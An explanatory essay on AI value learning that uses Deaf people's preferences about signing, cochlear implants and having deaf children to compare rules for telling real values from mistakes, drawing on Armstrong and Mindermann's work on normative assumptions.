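A reasonable explanation would also have to specify which choices are mistakes and how big the mistakes are. In one experiment, people's offers for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, a bias psychologists call anchoring. The effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of a person's biases would need to include details like that. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that reasonable explanations are longer than the useless ones.

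The conjecture is open to doubt. If brains contain something like wants and a planner, describing those might be the shortest way to reproduce what people do, just as a law of physics can be the shortest summary of many measurements.

Even so, simplicity would not rule out the reversed planner. Reversing both the wants and the planner in any explanation leaves the predicted behaviour the same, because the two reversals cancel out, and makes the program hardly any longer. Occam's razor therefore can't distinguish a couple who want a deaf child and choose sensibly from a couple who want a hearing child and always act against their own wishes.

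Looking inside people's brains might help in principle. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and calling his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, have guessed from his confident manner that he will win, and hope to flatter him by losing. Someone who could follow her reasoning could tell which it was, but they would first have to know which parts of her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner.

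### Borrowing people's judgment

To choose among explanations that predict the same behaviour, a system needs an assumption about what counts as a value or a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*, and no amount of observed behaviour can supply it. In the blog post *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong adds that such an assumption is part of the definition of what a person wants, so there is no independent answer to check it against.

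People seem to tell mistakes from values easily. They call one another irrational every day, and they often agree. Almost everyone, for example, considers anchoring a bias, not a real preference for paying prices close to a random number one has just heard. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some normative assumptions that they did not get from observation. A system might therefore learn those assumptions from human judgments.

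Armstrong describes a method in which people label a few examples for the system, such as "anchoring is a bias", and the system generalises from them. Once it could roughly identify biases, it could learn much more from psychology papers and novels, which would otherwise be just more human behaviour to predict. But biases and preferences may be too entangled in the brain for a few examples to separate them. The system would then classify the labelled cases correctly but make serious mistakes on others.

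People may agree about what others want largely because of empathy. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong argues that we understand other people by treating them as creatures like ourselves, and that the results feel like plain facts because we mostly do this in the same way. One reader objected that some preferences *are* plain facts, and that anyone who denied that he preferred a happy life to pure agony would be wrong. He may well be right, but the theorem holds either way. The couple may know what they value even though nobody else can deduce it from what they do.

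Empathy works best between people who are alike. A hearing person who imagines being in the Deaf couple's place is likely to keep their own lifelong attachment to hearing, which will make the couple's wish look like an obvious mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann warn that judgments of rationality differ between cultures. They cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People within one culture disagree too, and some change their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any division of someone's behaviour into values and mistakes also contains information about the cultural background of whoever made it. A sequel, also called *Normative assumptions*, adds that if some people describe their values and others label those descriptions as true or false, the system is using one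 group's biases to assess another's.

Anchoring is an easy case because people who show the bias usually agree that it is a mistake. Many Deaf people who would like a deaf child deny that this preference is a mistake, and most of the people who say it is one can hear.

### When agreement is evidence

An observer gives a preference a *mistake label* when they judge it to be an error that does not show what the person values. How much this label should change our minds depends on how often the observer also gives it to preferences that do show what the person values.

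In a hypothetical set of 200 preferences, 100 are real values and 100 are mistakes. Before anyone labels them, a given preference has a 50% chance of being a value.

| Who gives the mistake label | Mistakes labelled | Values labelled | Chance that a labelled preference is a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One discerning observer | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| One indiscriminate observer | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Two discerning observers, judging independently | 81 | 1 | About 1% |
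| Two discerning observers, one copying the other | 90 | 10 | 10% |

The discerning observer labels 90% of mistakes and 10% of values. Of the 100 labelled preferences, 10 are values, so the label lowers the chance that a preference is a value from 50% to 10%. The indiscriminate observer labels 90% of both. Half of the 180 labelled preferences are values, so the label leaves the chance at 50%, even though this observer catches as many mistakes as the discerning one.

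A second discerning observer helps a lot if the two judge independently. They will both label 81 of the mistakes (90% of 90) but only one of the values (10% of 10), so the chance that a preference they both label is a value falls from 10% to 1 in 82. If the second observer copies the first, the chance stays at 10%, and it would stay there even with a thousand copied labels.

### A majority with one assumption

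Observers can make the same errors without copying one another. Suppose all hearing people assume that nobody who understood what hearing is like would want a child to be without it. They would then call the couple's wish a mistake whether or not it was one. Each could reach this verdict alone and sincerely, but they would all be indiscriminate observers on this question, so a million of their labels would leave the chance that the wish is a mistake at 50%.

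We rarely know whether observers share an assumption like this. Suppose there is one chance in five that they do, and four in five that they are discerning and independent. If two observers both call the wish a mistake, the chance that it is a value falls from 50% to about 20%. But if ten observers all agree, the chance is about 29%, and if fifty do, it is about 49%. The chance rises because discerning observers each miss one mistake in ten, so fifty of them would hardly ever be unanimous. Complete agreement among so many people therefore suggests that it comes from a shared assumption.

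Hearing people have reasons to share an assumption about deafness. Many have never met a signer, and they tend to imagine *losing* their hearing when they think about being deaf. They have also been wrong before, since the nearly unanimous vote at Milan rested on beliefs about signing that later research refuted.

A system that learned from ordinary people's labels would learn mainly from this majority. A company that recruited 1,000 Americans at random could expect to get only one or two Deaf signers. Recruiting more people in the same way would make the average label more precise but would not correct an assumption that nearly all of them shared.

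None of this shows that the hearing majority is wrong. An observer who labels mistakes indiscriminately is still right about the real ones. Someone with other grounds for thinking the wish mistaken could still think so, but the majority's agreement gives them no further reason to.

Deaf observers can be indiscriminate too. If some of them would defend almost any preference for deafness, labelling only 10% of mistakes and 10% of values as mistakes, their approval would be as uninformative as the majority's disapproval. A judgment is more informative when it goes against what the observer's own group tends to assume. For example, Nancy Rarus of the National Association of the Deaf criticised Duchesneau and McCullough's choice. If someone in her position would label 30% of mistakes but only 5% of values as mistakes, her label alone would lower the chance that the couple's wish was a value to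 about 14%, which is further than any number of indiscriminate hearing critics could lower it.

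## How do different rules for spotting mistakes judge Deaf preferences?

A value learner cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a Deaf person's choice was a mistake, so its designers have to give it a rule for deciding. People already use several such rules on one another:

- Majority: a choice is a mistake if most people think it is.
- Experts: it is a mistake if the relevant experts think it is.
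- Regret: it is a mistake if the person who made it later regrets it.
- Full information: it is a mistake if the person would drop it on learning all the relevant facts.
- Experience: it is a mistake if people who have lived both ways advise against it.

Signing is a test of these rules, because research has since settled much of what people disputed about it in 1880. Someone applying a good rule in 1880 would have approved of signing, using only what people knew then.

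### Asking most people

Every observer has prejudices, but in a large and varied group these may partly cancel out. Liscow and Markovits (2022), in *Democratizing Behavioral Economics*, add a democratic argument for asking ordinary people. They object to governments relying on behavioural economists, who study people's systematic errors, to decide which choices are mistaken. Economists are unrepresentative of the public. At selective public universities in the United States, only 20% of economics professors are women, and 8% are Black or Hispanic, compared with 28.5% of the population. Liscow and Markovits would instead explain the evidence, including evidence about the public's own biases, to representative samples of the public and let them decide.

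Hearing people who knew the research on signing would be unlikely to vote as the delegates at Milan did. But a representative sample would include hardly any Deaf signers, so an assumption shared by hearing people could still decide the result. Sampling Deaf people instead would probably change the verdict on some questions, so the verdict depends heavily on which population is chosen.

What a majority-based rule counts as a mistake depends on the population. *Knowledge and attitude among the mothers of children* (2026) surveyed 215 mothers of young children and asked whether they would accept hearing aids or cochlear implants if their child needed them. In that group, 61.4% said no and 27.4% said yes, so a majority-based rule would count accepting these devices as the mistake.

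### Asking experts

Experts often know better than the chooser how a choice will turn out. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Sunstein (2020) generally wants regulators to respect people's choices about their own lives if those choices are informed and reasonably free of bias. But he points out that people have to predict how they will feel, and that outsiders may predict this far better when the question is technical.

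Sunstein discusses the economist Douglas Bernheim's distinction between direct judgments, about what people want for its own sake, and indirect judgments, about how to get it. In Bernheim's example, a woman who prefers apples picks a red box without knowing that it contains a pear. An expert on boxes could help her, but would have no special authority on whether she should prefer apples.

An ear surgeon's knowledge is mostly of the indirect kind. For example, *Candidacy for Cochlear Implantation in Prelingual Profoundly Deaf Adult Patients* followed 34 adults who had been profoundly deaf since before they learned to speak. A year after getting an implant, they recognised between zero and 100% of two-syllable words. The best-scoring 44% of them averaged about 65%, close to the scores of people who had once been able to hear. A surgeon can therefore tell a Deaf adult who refuses an implant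 because it could not possibly help that they may be wrong. But whether a one-in-two chance of understanding some speech is worth an operation to someone who is content to sign is not something the surgeon can judge.

The teachers at the 1880 Milan congress were wrong about whether signing prevents deaf children from learning. This is a question about means, which experts should be good at answering. The congress's result also depended on which experts attended.

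Research now supports early signing, but *Systems that support hearing families with deaf children* finds frequent reports of medical professionals warning that signing may delay speech. *Navigating sign language learning* (2025) reports that some speech therapists in the Netherlands advised hearing parents not to use the national sign language. A system that relied on a professional's advice could therefore reach a different answer about early signing from one that relied on the research.

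Experts are more united about having a deaf child. *Is it ever morally permissible to select for deafness in one's child?* says disapproval of selecting for deafness is widespread among hearing people, including mainstream philosophers and bioethicists. Among the clinicians Freeman and colleagues surveyed in Australia and New Zealand, 57% disagreed with the claim that deafness does not warrant thinking about reproductive choices. When asked about carrier screening, 55% wanted it to include deafness, 12% did not, and most of the rest were undecided. Knowing how likely a couple is to have a deaf child does not tell geneticists how good that child's life would be in a signing family.

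### Waiting for regret

Regret is an attractive test for mistakes because it relies on people's own standards, with the benefit of hindsight. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) describes deciding whether to work on a paper or go to the cinema. She realises that tomorrow she will be glad if she worked, and concludes that she should, which seems sensible.

In her next example, hearing parents must decide whether their deaf baby, Stevie, should have an implant. They have deaf friends who are glad that nobody "cured" them as babies. If the parents decline, Stevie will probably become a happy deaf adult whose character and friendships have been shaped in large part by his deafness. They will love that person and won't wish he were someone else, so they can expect to be glad that they declined.

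But the parents can also expect to be glad if they choose the implant, because they will love the person Stevie becomes with it too. The same reasoning therefore supports both declining and accepting the implant. Harman concludes that it must be flawed, even though the parents' later gladness would be reasonable.

In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) turns from the parents' feelings to the child's and shows that a child's gratitude can also mislead. She retells a story about an old clown from the Fratellini family, who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. Even if the father had predicted this gratitude, it would not have justified breaking his son's legs. Howard argues that parents should compare how the child would feel in every relevant future, not only in the one they are considering. Stevie might be glad with or without an implant,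 in which case that gladness gives the parents no reason to prefer either future.

People can be glad they had a treatment that failed. In *First generation CI recipients* (2025), none of 14 early cochlear implant recipients doubted the decision to implant. One, who had gone deaf from meningitis before learning to speak, gained no useful hearing from the device and no longer used it, but still recommended it to everyone.

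Studies of regret rarely compare people who made opposite choices. *Reviewing next of kin regrets in surgical decision-making* covers 18 studies that measured how many relatives regretted a decision about surgery, with results from 0 to 59%. Only one article compared treated and untreated children, and the treatment was birthmark removal. Parents regretted the decision less if their child had had the operation, but the two groups of children did not differ, so parents' regret is a poor substitute for asking the child.

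Behaviour, such as giving up a cochlear implant, might reveal regret that people do not report. Killan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Time course from cochlear implant surgery to non-use for congenitally deaf recipients*, looked for people at an English implant service who were born deaf, got an implant as children at least ten years earlier, and no longer used it. But someone can stop because the device doesn't help and still think their parents were right to try. Clinic records of non-use also can't show whether people whose parents declined surgery regret that decision, because they have no device to stop using.

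People can also be glad of their own lives without choosing the same for someone else. Bioethics Today's *The Impossibility of Regret* discusses the philosopher R. Jay Wallace, who sees no inconsistency in being glad of one's own disability while choosing that one's children not have it. That seems right, but it doesn't show that Deaf parents who choose differently are confused, as Wallace suggests parents who refuse an implant are. Deaf parents may want their child to be deaf for reasons unrelated to their feelings about their own past.

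### Imagining a better-informed person

The case for the full-information rule is that satisfying a preference based on a false belief does not help the person who holds it. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a man who smokes only because he thinks it is harmless. The paper leaves open whether an AI system should serve what such a man wants or what he would want if he knew smoking was harmful.

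De Font-Reaulx also argues that a system can often infer why someone has a preference. If Miriam gets a flu jab, she probably wants it to avoid the flu, not for its own sake. Similarly, a Deaf couple may want a deaf child partly because they want to be close to their child. A system that inferred this would be able to identify which facts could change the couple's minds.

However, this rule is only as reliable as the information of the observer applying it. An observer in 1880 might have believed that signs stopped children from speaking and from forming abstract ideas, and would have concluded that a fully informed signer would give up signing. An observer with today's evidence would conclude that the signer would keep signing.

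Many behavioural economists use a version of this rule. When people's choices are inconsistent, the economists treat some choices as errors and try to reconstruct what each person would have chosen with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. Critics and supporters call this *preference purification*. Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, for instance, suggest setting aside choices people made in conditions that impaired their thinking.

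If we applied the same test to hearing parents, we would have to set aside many of their choices too. In an Australian survey reported in *Communication, Psychosocial, and Educational Outcomes of Children with Cochlear Implants*, 60% of parents took less than three months to decide on an implant and 48% found the decision extremely stressful. Relatively few had consulted deaf adults or deaf organisations.

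In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) make the deeper objection that the method assumes each person has a perfectly rational inner self whose wishes are distorted by human psychology. Nobody has shown that this inner self exists or explained how it would form its preferences.

They illustrate this with Joe, who picks whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and an imagined SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but unlimited knowledge, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner may find that the reasons for cake and for fruit don't settle which to choose. He could then follow his inclination towards whatever is at the front, as Joe does, without making any error. So Joe may not have the hidden preference that an economist might expect SuperReasoner to reveal by ignoring the layout.

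Losing something feels worse than failing to gain it, which could affect decisions about deafness. In an experiment with coffee mugs, students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, but students who already owned the mug wanted $7.12 to give it up. Neither price is obviously the correct one. A hearing person thinks of deafness as the loss of hearing, while a Deaf person may think of a cure as the loss of a language and a community. Correcting for this effect would require a neutral starting point, which is hard to define.

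Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear. People who pay more than they need to for identical electricity have made one, because anybody can compare the prices. A parent who avoids signing in the belief that it will stop a child from talking is in a similar position, because researchers can check that belief. But the question of whether a Deaf woman would still refuse an implant after weighing everything may not have an answer until she decides.

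Full information can also change the person. If it includes knowing what it is like to grow up hearing, then the fully informed version of a woman born deaf is someone with a different childhood and probably a different first language. That version's advice might be no more relevant to her than any other hearing woman's. It makes more sense to ask what the Deaf woman would want if she knew the facts she could learn, such as how well implants work for adults like her. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, make the general point that preferences alone cannot determine what "full information" should include, so someone has to decide that on other grounds.

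### Asking people about their own preferences

Armstrong has proposed that an AI system should identify many small preferences in a person's thinking, give each a weight, and raise or lower that weight according to whether the person wants to have the preference. If someone fears flying and wishes they didn't, the system would give the fear less weight. The system would also correct for false beliefs. If a man wants to date someone only because he wrongly expects it to make him happy and respected, the system would record that he wants happiness and respect.

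A rule based on how people view their own preferences would distinguish a Deaf couple who have thought about their wish for a deaf child and endorse it from a couple who are troubled by that wish. A rule that only compared their choices would treat the two couples alike.

The order of the corrections matters, though. Hearing teachers told some signers that their language was not a real one. A signer who believed them and is ashamed of signing as a result may wish to like it less, and a system that counted this wish before correcting the belief would undervalue signing. Deaf people have also been told what they really prefer more often than most people have, and Armstrong expects that people who are told this will tend to reject the description, even if it is a good one.

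### Asking people who have lived both ways

People who have experienced both options know things that others can't easily imagine. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman can rationally decide whether to become a mother by relying on what mothers tell her, even if she can't picture motherhood. She also considers the objection that mothers are unreliable witnesses because they are glad their own children exist. Someone who has built a life among Deaf people, or among hearing people, could be similarly biased.

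The experience rule works best for signing, because many deaf people have lived both with and without it. The 63 deaf adults in *Production of real signs but not pseudosigns affected by age of acquisition* had used ASL as their preferred language for 29 years on average. Some had started as late as 14, after attending schools that prohibited signing or being the only deaf child in their class. The researchers were studying ASL users, so they would have missed anyone who had tried signing and given it up. But if large numbers of deaf people had returned to speech, it would have been hard to overlook, and the Deaf clubs filled with former pupils of oral schools.

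This rule works less well for hearing, since nobody has been both born deaf and born hearing. The best witnesses on having a deaf child would be Deaf parents who have raised both deaf and hearing children. They could say whether the difference in closeness was as large as they had expected, but not what either child would have been like with the other's hearing.

People with relevant experience can still be wrong. Carbonera supported speech teaching at Milan, and the National Association of the Deaf's 1991 prediction about children with implants proved wrong for most of the children studied since. The association's members knew what it was like to grow up deaf, but this gave them no special insight into how a new device would work in young children.

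### The verdicts

Here is how each rule would probably judge the four preferences. Nobody polled the public about signing in 1880, so the majority's verdict for that year is a guess.

| Preference | Majority | Experts | Regret | Full information | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To sign, judged in 1880 | Probably a mistake | Mistake | Not a mistake | Mistake, given the beliefs of the time | Not a mistake |
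| To sign, judged now | Probably not a mistake | Not a mistake | Not a mistake | Not a mistake | Not a mistake |
| To refuse treatment for oneself | Probably a mistake | Depends on the person | Usually not a mistake | Depends on the reason | Witnesses disagree |
| To decline it for a child | Depends who is asked | Usually a mistake | No clear verdict | Depends on the reason | No clear verdict |
| To have a deaf child | Mistake | Usually a mistake | No clear verdict | Depends on the reason | No clear verdict |

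Only the regret and experience rules would have supported signing in 1880, because both depend on people who signed. The other rules let hearing observers rely on what they already believed.

The regret rule's support for Deaf preferences is weaker evidence than the experience rule's. People tend to be glad of the lives they have, so the regret rule rarely counts any major choice as a mistake, even when it is one. The experience rule would have counted a preference for signing as a mistake if most deaf people who had learned both speech and signs had advised against signing.

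Hearing people tend to imagine losing their own hearing, and this is the main reason the rules disagree about adults who refuse treatment. Most Deaf adults in the surveys Lane cited would have refused an implant, which suggests that few of those who did refuse one regretted it. People who have had implants disagree about them, and many of the enthusiasts grew up hearing. A surgeon can tell an adult what results to expect, which may change the minds of those who refused because they thought implants were useless.

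When parents decline treatment for a child, the two rules that did best on signing are little help, because parents can expect to be glad either way and no one has lived both of the child's possible lives. Experts have good evidence that early implants usually help children learn speech, so parents who refuse because they doubt this are making a factual mistake. If parents refuse because they want the child to grow up Deaf, the experts' evidence can show what the child might lose, but not whether that upbringing is what the parents really want.

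Most people and most experts object to having a deaf child on purpose, but they may be judging only whether the choice is wrong. Someone can think that a couple should not choose a deaf embryo and still believe that the couple truly want one, so calling the choice wrong does not show that it was an *error*, in the sense of failing to reflect what the couple value.

### Recording a value and acting on it

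A system can record a preference as a real value without helping to satisfy it. This distinction matters most when a child will live with the result. Deaf parents may sincerely value a Deaf upbringing for their baby, and a system would be wrong to record this as confusion. But the baby also has interests, including any claim to an open future, and the parents' sincerity does not determine how much those interests should count.

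Sunstein's presumption in favour of respecting informed choices covers only the choices people make about their own lives. It supports a Deaf adult who refuses a cochlear implant, but not parents who refuse one for a child or hearing parents who choose one. Either decision by parents needs a further argument about the child.

There can also be good reason not to interfere with a choice that a system judges to be a mistake. Judge Feeney had no doubt that implants would be in the interest of Lee Larson's sons, but she refused to order the surgery. *Hearing Parents' Voices* argues similarly about the law in general. From the hearing world's perspective, it says, implants appear to be in a profoundly deaf child's best interests, but a government could harm the child by forcing an implant on an uncommitted family.

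If a system didn't distinguish between whether parents are mistaken about what they want and whether to overrule them for their child's sake, its designer would have a reason to misdescribe them. A designer who wanted every deaf child to have an implant could label every refusal an error. The system would then appear to follow the parents' true wishes when it was overruling them for the child's sake. Recording the two judgments separately would force the designer to defend overruling the parents openly.

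### Keeping several readings open

If the rules disagree, a system could assign probabilities to several explanations of a preference instead of picking one rule. To do this usefully, it has to record people's reasons, because a preference for "no implant" looks the same whether the parents fear surgery, think implants never work or want a child who shares their language. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

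Edelman and colleagues want systems to represent what people care about and why. In one example, an assistant learns that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. Similarly, a system that represented the parents' reasons for refusing could identify which refusals new evidence might change.

Keeping an open mind has a downside when a decision is due. Suppose Deaf parents of a six-month-old deaf baby tell a system that they don't want an implant. The system assigns equal probability to two explanations: they value a Deaf upbringing, or they wrongly believe implants never work and would otherwise want one. Say that acting on the wrong explanation loses 10 points, and each month spent finding out which is right loses 1 point, because the baby is getting older and the parents have to keep defending their decision.

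If the system guesses now, it will be wrong half the time and lose 5 points on average. If a month of conversation would reveal the truth, it should wait, because waiting will lose only 1 point. If finding out would take more than five months, it should guess. If it is already 90% sure of one explanation, guessing loses only 1 point on average, so it should not spend more than a month finding out.

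The points in this example hide a difficult judgment by treating the child's loss of early hearing and the parents' loss of a shared Deaf life as amounts of the same thing. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that people may have no complete ranking of the things they value, and suggests alternatives such as giving each option a range of values instead of a single number. Using ranges is more honest, but if they overlap, the system may have no best option to recommend. Somebody still has to decide, and at present that is usually the parents.

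While the system is undecided, the baby goes without an implant, just as if the system had accepted the parents' refusal. Meanwhile, the parents can sign with the baby, which gives the child a first language whichever explanation turns out to be right.
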